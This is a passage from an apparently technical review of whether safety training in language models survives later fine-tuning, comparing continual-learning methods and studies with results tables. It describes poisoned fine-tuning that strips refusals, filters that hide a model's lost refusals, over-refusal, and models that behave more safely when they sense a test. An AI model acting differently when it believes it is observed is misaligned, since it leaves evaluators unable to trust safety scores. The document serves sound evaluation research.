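where $o_k$ is the raw output, $p_k$ is the probability it turns into, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets nearly the largest possible push. The regularisation penalty does not grow to match, so the new data dominate early training. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 brought no significant improvement.

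The accuracies that van de Ven and Tolias report fit the same pattern. Without task labels, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on Permuted MNIST from 78.5% to 94.3%, while joint training reached 97.6%. On Split MNIST, it raised accuracy only from 59.2% to 64.0%, while joint training reached 98.4%. The two sequences also differ in how many tasks and possible answers they have, so resemblance may not account for the whole gap.

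The same formula applies when a language model chooses its next token. Suppose a model refuses too often. When a programmer asks how to kill a process, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the first token of a refusal and 0.02 to the first token of the training answer (these numbers are invented). The gradients at those two outputs are 0.9 and −0.98, so the update strongly reduces the model's tendency to refuse. When the question is about baking bread, the refusal token already has a very low probability, so its gradient is small and the update does little to reduce refusal.

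The later data in a safety test should therefore include harmless material close to sensitive topics, such as computer security, pharmacology, chemistry or crime fiction. Every answer in that material must be one the model ought to give, or the experiment tests poisoned fine-tuning instead. The argument from gradients is weaker for a model that already answers such questions well, but the material still belongs in the test because customers in these fields will train on data like it.

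The parallel with permuted digits is limited, because training on data far from dangerous topics can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues found this effect after training on everyday instructions, which nobody had chosen for their closeness to anything dangerous. A study therefore needs training data both close to dangerous topics and far from them. If refusals survive training on school maths, that is little reason to expect them to survive training on pharmacology. Over-refusal also needs closer attention when the training data is close to sensitive topics, because such training ought to remove some refusals.

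### The model without an outside filter

A language model seems to meet the second condition automatically, since it writes recipes and refusals with the same output. But the product around it may also include a filter, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers. Training the chat model leaves the filter unchanged, much as training one head can leave another unchanged. An evaluator who tests the whole product might therefore measure the same low attack success rate (ASR) before and after later training, even if the chat model had stopped refusing.

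A filter is like a head in that it does part of the old task and the new data cannot change it, though a filter blocks answers rather than choosing them. To learn what later training did to the model, evaluators have to score the model without the filter. If customers will use the model behind a filter, evaluators should also test the filtered system and give it a separate column in the score matrix.

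A comparison is hard to interpret when the two set-ups differ in more than one way. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the provider's filter active, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without that filter. The model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other, so a difference in results need not come from the filter.

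With LoRA, a company could also send suspicious requests to the original weights and everything else to the adapted model. That might be a sensible product, and the original weights would forget nothing, for the same reason that five separate networks forget nothing. But the product's safety would depend on how well the company sorts the requests.

The question format can also limit a model's possible answers, as a separate output head for each task does. If an evaluator asks a model to pick the safer of two answers, or compares only the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Sure", the test excludes every other reply. A model could pass such a test and still, when writing freely, apologize and then give the harmful instructions. The main score should therefore come from freely written answers.

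### Prompts that announce a safety test

When Farquhar and Gal masked the irrelevant outputs, networks that had seemed to forget four of five tasks did well on all five without further training. A prompt can help a language model in a similar way. If the evaluator's system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests, it may bring back refusals that ordinary users would never see. A company that always deploys the model with such a prompt should test it that way, but anyone who has the weights can change or remove the prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training. This removes one source of error, but a prompt that tells the model to refuse would still help it in both tests.

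A single sentence can hint to a model that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. When the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%, as scored by a language-model judge. Scoring the answers by counting refusal keywords showed almost no change, from 17.9% to 17.4%.

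Saying that the situation was real lowered compliance even further, to 12.2%, so the result does not establish that the models refused because they recognised a test. Either sentence may have signalled that the answer mattered. For test design, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. One added sentence moved the measured rate by about five points, as much as some of the changes a persistence study might be designed to detect.

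Models can also detect a test without being told about it. Nayan and colleagues found that 24 of 37 models could tell test conversations from real use better than chance. Part of this ability came from recognizing the format, because several of the better models dropped to about chance when the researchers varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently. Evaluators can remove some of the cues by phrasing harmful requests as ordinary users would, with typos and background detail, instead of in the clipped style of a benchmark.

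Later training can also change how readily a model recognises a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, counted how often an open model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, using checkpoints from every stage of its training. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with direct preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it.

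*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that other studies associate such remarks with more refusals and inflated safety scores. If the association is causal, later training that makes a model less likely to recognise tests could raise its measured ASR without changing its behaviour toward real users. Training that makes it more likely to recognise them could hide a real loss of refusals.

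Counting how often a model mentions being tested at each checkpoint would help, but only for models that write out their reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined.

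### Replay, and who has the safety data

A method's success at retaining old tasks can come entirely from a small number of stored examples. One version of VCL keeps 40 images from each Split MNIST task and trains on them just before the test. In *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2019) repeated this procedure but reset the method's assumptions about the weights before each task, which removed the part that was supposed to protect old knowledge. On single-headed Split MNIST, this version did exactly as well as the full one.

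For safety, the stored examples are harmful requests paired with refusals. A study should report how many it used, where they came from, and whether they were used throughout later training or only at the end. Timing matters because a little refusal training just before the test could make almost any method look good. Generated examples count too. Anyone with the safety-trained weights can send the model harmful requests, save its refusals and mix them into later training, much as VGR does with its generated digits.

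Replay is a legitimate remedy for forgetting, and researchers have tried it on language models. Whether the test should include it depends on who will do the later training.

| Who trains | Original safety data | Filter on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Available | The developer can run one |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Available only if the provider has it and adds it | The provider can run one |
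| A stranger with open weights | Often unavailable | None, unless the stranger adds one |

A claim about whether safety training survives in released weights needs at least one run without replay, which means mixing old safety examples into the later training data. Suppose a developer finds that its model's refusals survive when 5% of the later data are old safety examples. That is useful evidence about the developer's own next update, but little evidence about what happens when a hobbyist downloads the model and trains it on role-play stories. The hobbyist could add a public safety dataset, as Qi and colleagues did with incomplete success, or use the model's own refusals, but may not think to. Someone who wants the refusals gone has no reason to do either.

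Even developers may not be able to keep all their old training data. Van de Ven and Tolias note that privacy or limited memory can rule this out, and safety examples drawn from real users' conversations could raise privacy problems.

### Several later stages

Safety training followed by one round of fine-tuning is a two-task experiment. In Farquhar and Gal's results, VCL with stored images looked as good as VGR after two tasks, and a difference appeared only over the longer sequence. They also explain why early success may not last. Elastic weight consolidation estimates each weight's importance from the network's state at the end of a task, and the estimate holds only near that state. After many more tasks, the network may have moved far from it.

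Language models go through a sequence of training stages, so a test should include at least two, and preferably more, stages after safety training, each with different data. Extra passes over the same dataset lengthen a stage but don't add a new one.

The order of the stages can also affect the result. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the digits among the tasks at random in each run, so that no single order decided the outcome. Twenty runs of a large language model would be expensive, but even two would show whether refusals that survive training on maths and then chemistry also survive when the order is reversed.

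Some later training has no clear stages, for instance when a company keeps adding new conversations to its data. An evaluator can then save checkpoints at fixed intervals and use them as the rows of the score matrix. Farquhar and Gal list unclear task boundaries among the harder conditions that a test could add to the basic five.

### Whether one list can fit every use

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2022) object to drawing up such lists, calling the search for precise desiderata "ill-posed" because different applications need different experiments. The existing lists do disagree about keeping old data. Hussain and colleagues set four conditions that allow a limited memory of old examples, while Farquhar and Gal warn that keeping even small amounts of old data might break privacy law.

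Mundt and colleagues offer a chart on which researchers mark what kind of problem they studied and which of 15 measures they reported, such as the amount of stored data, the order of the tasks and the number of training steps. A fuller chart does not mean a better experiment. Mundt and colleagues filled one in for five methods tested on the same kinds of image dataset, and the set-ups differed so much that they advise against comparing the results directly.

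Their objection has less force against Farquhar and Gal than against a strict checklist. Farquhar and Gal ask for each condition "either to be respected or to be explicitly mentioned as absent", and they accept that some uses justify leaving a condition out. A developer about to release one more update, with replay and behind its own filter, can reasonably test that setup, and the result supports a claim about that update and that filter.

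A default list still has an advantage for safety, because readers can see from a study's declared gaps which conclusions not to draw. If a study used only one later training stage, its low attack success rate (ASR) is no evidence about the rate after a third. If its prompts contained a safety instruction, the result may not hold for users who leave the instruction out. A chart with no defaults records the same facts, but readers have to work out which ones are weaknesses.

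Unlike the five conditions, the chart includes the amount of data and the number of training steps, so a reader could see if a later training stage was too short to test anything.

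## Experiments that treat safety as the first task

If later training weakens refusals the way training on a second digit task erases a model's ability to do the first, methods that protect the first digit task should protect refusals too. Alssum and colleagues tested this prediction for a fine-tuning service, where the provider runs both stages of training but cannot choose what the customer uploads.

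The researchers did their own safety training on three base models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, using 10,000 examples from a public dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound dangerous, included to limit over-refusal. Because the researchers had the original safety data, they could replay examples from it, which Qi and colleagues could not do when they tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo.

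The later training used either 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python coding tasks. Every run used LoRA and made three passes over the data. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests, and the reported attack success rate (ASR) is the average over the three.

### How the methods protect an earlier task

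Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) here measures each weight's importance on the safety examples. The estimate $F_i$ is large if a small change to weight $i$ would change the model's answers to them a lot. Later training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the weight's value after safety training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

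Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples at this stage. It keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model and runs each of the customer's examples through both copies. In this version it compares their last hidden states, the numbers from which a model computes its next token, and adds the squared difference to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

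The model can still learn to solve maths problems, but the loss rises whenever its internal response to them drifts from the original.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores some safety examples and uses them to correct the direction of each update. It computes one gradient on the customer's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, and one on the stored examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would raise the loss on the safety examples, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

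$$g = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

In a model with two weights, let $g_{\text{user}} = (1, -1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$. The dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the first weight changes as planned and the second stays the same. If the step is small, the loss on the stored examples hardly changes.

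Dark experience replay (DER) stores each safety example together with the safety-trained model's logits $z$, its raw scores for every possible next token. Later training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

on the stored examples, where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current logits. The penalty is smallest when the model reproduces all its old scores, including those for words that the refusal does not contain. Refresh Learning also replays stored refusals, but before each update it takes a small noisy step in the opposite direction, so that the model unlearns a little before it learns.

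MagMax merges models after training is over. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after both stages, and keeps the larger one. If a weight was 0.03 above its base value after safety training and 0.01 below it after both stages, MagMax keeps the +0.03. It then scales the changes it kept and adds them to the base model.

### Results with harmless data

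These results are for LLaMA2-7B. The methods that store safety examples kept 250 for maths and film reviews and 500 for code, equal to 5% of the customer's data.

| Method | ASR after maths | Maths score | ASR after film reviews | ASR after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
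| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Every method lowered the ASR on every task, and the three that store safety examples kept it below 2%. DER did slightly worse at maths than plain fine-tuning, solving 110 of the 500 test problems compared with 124, though part of the gap could be chance. The tables omit the ASR from before the later training, so readers cannot calculate from them how much of the original safety gain survived.

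LwF provides the best support for the comparison with forgetting. It never trains on refusals during the later stage, so it can only preserve those the model already gives. Yet holding the model's internal response to maths problems in place was enough to cut the ASR from 66.0% to 2.7%. This fits the digit experiment, where learning the new task damaged the old one as a side effect. The LwF model may also simply have changed less, since it solved 22 fewer maths problems than the plainly fine-tuned model.

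EWC fits the comparison less well. After training on maths, it kept the new skill almost intact but prevented only about a third of the harmful answers. After training on code, it prevented most of them but weakened the new skill. The penalty may have been too weak for maths and too strong for code. Or EWC's premise may fail here, because the weights that matter for safety may be the same ones the new task needs.

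### Poisoned data and over-refusal

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Plain fine-tuning gave an ASR between 76.7% and 86.9%, depending on the task, while DER kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%. With A-GEM, which had done well on harmless data, the ASR rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. Alssum and colleagues attribute this rise to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the stored refusals.

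Much simpler methods came close to DER. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data and trains on them in the ordinary way, and its ASR was between 5.8% and 7.2%. Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, had a lower ASR than DER on maths and code, though it also scored lower on those tasks. Replay itself therefore seems to matter more than the refinements continual learning has added to it.

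With more poison, LwF collapsed. These are the ASRs after maths training:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

The paper suggests that copying a teacher works badly when the new data differ too much from the teacher's training data. That alone would not explain such a sudden jump between 10% and 20%. The 10% result also looks odd, because on each of the three tasks in the main tables, LwF's ASR is the same to one decimal place with and without poison. Someone should repeat the 10% run before relying on it.

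Over-refusal rates are available only for the models trained with 10% poison. Models trained with plain fine-tuning refused about 1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, averaged over three sets of such requests, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% for LwF, 8.9% to 16.1% for DER and 8.5% to 23.5% for Lisa. Without a figure from before the later training, it is unclear whether DER made the model more cautious or preserved caution that the safety training had already produced.

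DER also worked on the other two models after maths training. On Mistral-7B it reduced the ASR from 83.7% to 7.1%, and on Gemma-2B from 78.8% to 4.0%. LwF did worse, with ASRs of 12.5% and 11.1%, and it lowered Mistral's maths score by 13 points.

### Whether safety is forgotten more than other skills

In the digit experiment, either task could come first. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether a model forgets a safety task more than an ordinary skill when each is trained first. They trained the base version of LLaMA2-7B on one safety task and one skill, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each.

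The three skills were answering science questions and two kinds of common-sense questions. The three safety tasks were labeling statements about 13 demographic groups as toxic or not, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding gracefully when somebody objects to an offensive remark. In all nine pairings, performance on the safety task fell more when it was trained first than performance on the skill did when the skill was trained first. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for skills.

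Losses on individual tasks varied widely around the averages. The stereotype questions lost 43 to 47 points after two of the skills, whereas the conversation task never lost more than 4.4. Ung and colleagues think the format may explain part of this difference, because only the conversation task allowed free-form answers. One of the skills also had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only about 61% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. None of the safety tasks measured refusals, so the result is better evidence about toxicity and bias than about harmful requests.

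The losses were also uneven across groups. If $\theta_A$ is the model after safety task $A$ and $\theta_{AB}$ the model after the later skill $B$, forgetting for group $g$ is

$$\text{Forgetting}_{A,g} = \mathrm{Acc}_A(\theta_A, g) - \mathrm{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB}, g),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_A(\cdot, g)$ is accuracy on the examples about that group. Biased forgetting is the excess over forgetting on the task as a whole:

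$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g} = \text{Forgetting}_{A,g} - \text{Forgetting}_A.$$

In the worst case, accuracy fell by 38 points on toxic statements overall and by 48 points on statements about Muslims, a biased forgetting of 10 points. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell the most after training on each of the three skills, while the order of the other groups varied more. A safety average can therefore hide a group for which the model has become much worse.

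Ung and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss function. At the end of training on task $A$ the gradient is close to zero, so if later training moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on $A$ rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. Training on the toxicity and stereotype tasks ended where this curvature was much higher than for the skill tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. But with only six tasks, one or two could produce most of that fit.

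### Choosing what to train on

By that bound, later training does less damage if it moves the weights less. Bach and colleagues use a related idea and leave out the training examples that would move the weights most. Their method needs no safety data. It discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, computes the size of the gradient that each remaining example would produce, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

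To check that gradient size matters, they trained two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 instructions in Dolly, chosen in different ways.

| Examples used | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before later training) | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 18.4% |
| Random | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Gradients near the median | 4.9% | 5.8% |

Random selection is the important control, because training on fewer examples does less damage whichever ones they are. Over the full sequence of four tasks, Llama's average ASR was 44.2% with plain fine-tuning, 40.2% with EWC, 31.9% with random selection and 18.3% with gradient-based selection. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, EWC did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, at 31.0% against 27.8%, while gradient-based selection had an ASR of 5.0%.

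The examples with the largest gradients mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and were not about dangerous subjects. A chat model that normally writes at length has to change a lot to produce such short answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because labelling film reviews, which also calls for short answers, did the least damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than choosing the middle group, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points, which is another instance of the stability–plasticity trade-off.

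A provider that has safety data must decide which examples to add. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,483 safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 everyday instructions, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most. They then compared refusals chosen evenly across categories of harm with randomly chosen safety examples.

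| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most when few examples were added and hardly mattered at 500. Over-refusal rose as more examples were added. The title describes this as preventing forgetting, but the paper lists its main model only as LLaMA 2 7B, the name of the base version. If the experiments used the base version, it had few refusals to forget, and the added examples were teaching it to refuse. Selection also helped with two chat models, by a smaller margin.

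### Several stages, in different orders

Protection that works for one later stage may fail over several. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. With 10% safety examples mixed into every stage, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three stages and 50.9 after five. Without those examples, it fell to 43.6 and then 24.9. Their own method keeps updates away from directions that matter for the safety examples, and retrains briefly on safety data if a check after a stage shows that safety has dropped too far. With this method, the score after five stages was 81.6.

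This safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so some of the decline may be in the last two, which refusal examples do not teach. The absolute scores also warrant caution. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, starts at 88.7, so it must refuse at least 66% of harmful requests even if it is perfectly truthful and unbiased. But *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that a version of the same model gave harmful answers to 52.1% of requests from the same benchmark.

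Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained that model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. With plain LoRA training, the average ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending only on the order. Training on science questions first raised Llama's ASR to 10.4%, but the two sequences that ended with them had an average final ASR of 47.7%. In one Mistral sequence, training on code last lowered the ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%. Testing only one order could easily have understated the average increase.

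### How the experiments compare with the desiderata

| Study | Later stages | Replay of safety examples | Later data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ung and colleagues | 1 | Only in a separate repair stage | Science and common-sense questions | Mostly fixed-choice questions |
| Pham and colleagues | 1 | In all runs but the control | Everyday instructions | Free answers; over-refusal |
| Alssum and colleagues | 1 | In some methods | Maths, film reviews or code | Free answers; over-refusal only with poison |
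| Bach and colleagues | 4 | None | Instructions, maths, medical exams, reading | Free answers; no over-refusal |
| Guo and colleagues (*SafeAnchor*) | 3 to 5 | In some methods | Medicine, law, code, finance, science | Refusal, truthfulness and bias combined |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 3 | In some runs | Code, German summaries, science questions | Free answers; over-refusal |

The three studies with one later stage do not meet Farquhar and Gal's condition on the number of tasks, and Alssum and colleagues' very low ASRs come from one of these studies. Most of the later data have little to do with sensitive topics. Medical questions come closest, but exam questions about diagnosis are still fairly different from a pharmacist's questions about lethal doses. The models are small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, so the experiments do not show how well the methods would work on the largest models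 now in use.

### Keeping old refusals or teaching new ones

Replay can preserve what a model already does, or it can teach the model something new. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these effects by using the same 500 stored examples in three sets of runs. The first set trained the model on the written answers, most of which were refusals. The second trained it to match the original model's logits for those answers, as in DER, and the third did both. The table gives averages over three orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless requests that the model refused, all chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones.

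| Replay | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Mistral had given harmful answers to half of the requests before any of this training, so its ASR of 1.0% cannot be the result of retaining earlier refusals. The written answers taught it to refuse, and it also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Matching the original logits kept both models close to their original behavior, including Llama's excessive refusals. If DER had the same effect in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, much of the over-refusal they measured probably came from the original safety training.

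Replay is a well-supported remedy for small models whose provider controls the training. A few hundred examples are often enough, and scores on the new tasks barely fall. Ung and colleagues found that even after the later training, retraining on 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, almost restored performance on their safety tasks. The provider has to choose between keeping the model as it was and making it stricter, and should measure over-refusal in either case. Adding more harmless examples to the store helps reduce over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% in two Mistral runs that used both kinds of replay, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, while the ASR rose by 1 to 6.

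Replay is much less informative about why refusals weaken without it. It would work if training on maths had disturbed the refusals by accident. It would also work if the new data had taught the model to comply in general, because the stored examples would then teach it the exceptions. Matching the old logits does not distinguish these explanations either, since it penalises any change in the response to a stored request, whatever the cause.

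## How much of a safety gain survives, and what the model reverts to

An attack success rate (ASR) measured after later training shows how safe the model is now, but not how much of its safety training survived. Measuring that also requires knowing how safe the model would have been without safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) combines these figures into a persistence share for software agents. The share averaged 84%, which is surprising given how many earlier studies found that refusals collapsed. Where safety does erode, researchers disagree about whether the model drifts back toward what it learned in pretraining or toward whatever the new data teach.

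### The persistence share

The calculation needs three copies of one model. The first gets only safety training, the second only later training, and the third gets safety training followed by later training. If their safety scores are $s_S$, $s_L$ and $s_{SL}$, the persistence share is

$$P = \frac{s_{SL} - s_L}{s_S - s_L}.$$

The share is 1 if later training did not reduce safety, and 0 if it left the model no safer than it would have been without safety training.

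The invented model from the earlier example refused 98% of harmful requests after safety training and 75% after further training on maths and code. If a copy trained only on maths and code refuses 10%, the share of the safety gain that survives is (75 − 10) / (98 − 10), or 74%. The baseline could also be the original model, which refused 20% before any of this training. That gives (75 − 20) / (98 − 20), or 71%. If training on maths and code alone had raised refusals to 50%, Plaut's formula would give (75 − 50) / (98 − 50), or only 52%.

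The loss is 23 points in all three cases. Writing $b$ for the baseline makes it easier to see what changes:

$$P = 1 - \frac{s_S - s_{SL}}{s_S - b}.$$

A higher baseline makes the gain from safety training smaller, so the same loss is a larger share of it. With the original model as the baseline, $P$ is the part of the improvement that remains. With Plaut's baseline, $P$ is the difference safety training still makes to a model that will get the later training anyway. Plaut prefers this version because the original model's score reflects its developers' decisions rather than the effects of the training under study.

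The persistence share is unreliable when safety training has raised the score only slightly, because that gain is the denominator. If safety training lifts the score from 50% to 54% and later training lowers it to 52%, the share is 50%, but a one-point error in the final score would make it 25% or 75%. Plaut's safety scores avoid this problem, but some of his helpfulness scores, to which he applies the same formula, do not. For one model, the helpfulness share was −132%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1,040% to −24%. A study that reports a persistence share should print the underlying scores next to it.

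### The experiment with software agents

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts as an agent and a second model simulates its tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how large. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead. Refusing is rarely the safe response in these tasks. Another task is to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the most dangerous responses.

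A language-model judge scored each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for judging helpfulness, so an agent that completes a task recklessly can still score 3 for helpfulness.

Plaut expected to start with four safe open models, of 7 to 14 billion weights, and watch helpfulness training make them less safe. But the models averaged only about 1.35 for safety, although their developers had already trained them to be safe. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Since they had little safe behaviour to lose, he first gave them safety training of his own.

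The training data came from 3,888 attempts at the tasks by 27 models. Each pair combined a better attempt with a worse one, at least two points apart. Safety pairs were ranked by safety score and helpfulness pairs by helpfulness score. Both stages used direct preference optimisation with LoRA. Each run trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with three random splits. The two judges were Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Any model trained on one judge's scores was tested by the other, so that it couldn't succeed by learning its own judge's quirks.

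The table shows Plaut's scores averaged over the four models and both judges, for the setting that let training move each model further from its starting point.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

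The persistence share is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or 84%. The tighter setting also gave 84% on average, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105% across the two settings. Using the original models as the baseline raises the figure in the table only slightly, to 86%.

The share differs much more by judge, at 102% for the models that Qwen judged and 72% for those that GPT-5 mini judged. Because of the swap, the two groups had also trained on different scores, so it is unclear whether the judging or the training caused the gap.

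Helpfulness seemed far less durable. When safety training came second, 11% of the helpfulness gain survived at the looser setting and 4% at the tighter one.

### Whether the helpfulness training worked

Plaut concedes that his helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective, and although he doubts it, his own scores make it a serious possibility. The training barely changed the original models' helpfulness score (2.21 compared with 2.22). The safety-trained models had more room to improve, since their helpfulness had fallen to 1.48, yet the same training raised it only to 1.62, less than a fifth of the way to the level of the models trained only on helpfulness. If the later training taught the models little, it also had little chance to erase their safety training, so the 84% may reflect weak later training more than durable safety.

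The low share for helpfulness also needs a different reading, because helpfulness training had added nothing to the original average and so there was hardly any gain for safety training to remove. The formula counts the whole difference between 2.21 and 1.48 as a gain, but most of it is helpfulness the models had before Plaut trained them. The scores do show that safety training made the agents less helpful whether or not helpfulness training came first.

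Plaut points out that both stages held the model close to its starting point in the same way, yet safety training changed it a great deal. The constraint therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it's still possible that the model had little to learn from the helpfulness examples. He also suggests that the two goals may overlap in these tasks. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training may do little to change its behavior.

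A plasticity check could help separate these explanations. An evaluator would keep training the safety-trained models until their helpfulness reached about 2.2, then measure safety again. If safety stayed near its present level, the claim of persistence would be much stronger. If safety fell as helpfulness recovered, the 84% would apply only to training that had stopped early. If helpfulness never rose, the later training would be too weak to test persistence.

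The second outcome is quite plausible. Across all of Plaut's training runs, models that became safer generally became less helpful, and a linear fit explains 77% of the variation. The benchmark does allow a model to do well on both, since GPT-5.1 scored above 2 on both measures with either judge. None of the trained models achieved this, even when Plaut trained them on both goals at once.

### The compression argument for reversion

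The persistence share measures how much safety a model loses but not what replaces it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. If they are right, later data could make a model less safe without teaching it anything harmful, because almost any further training would let the older behaviour return.

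Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a passage, a suitable code can store that passage in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means better compression. Ji and colleagues consider a model of limited capacity that compresses three datasets together. $D_1$ is the huge pretraining set, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment set, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of later data. As $D_3$ grows, the model fits both older sets less well. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly it fits them. Then

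$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

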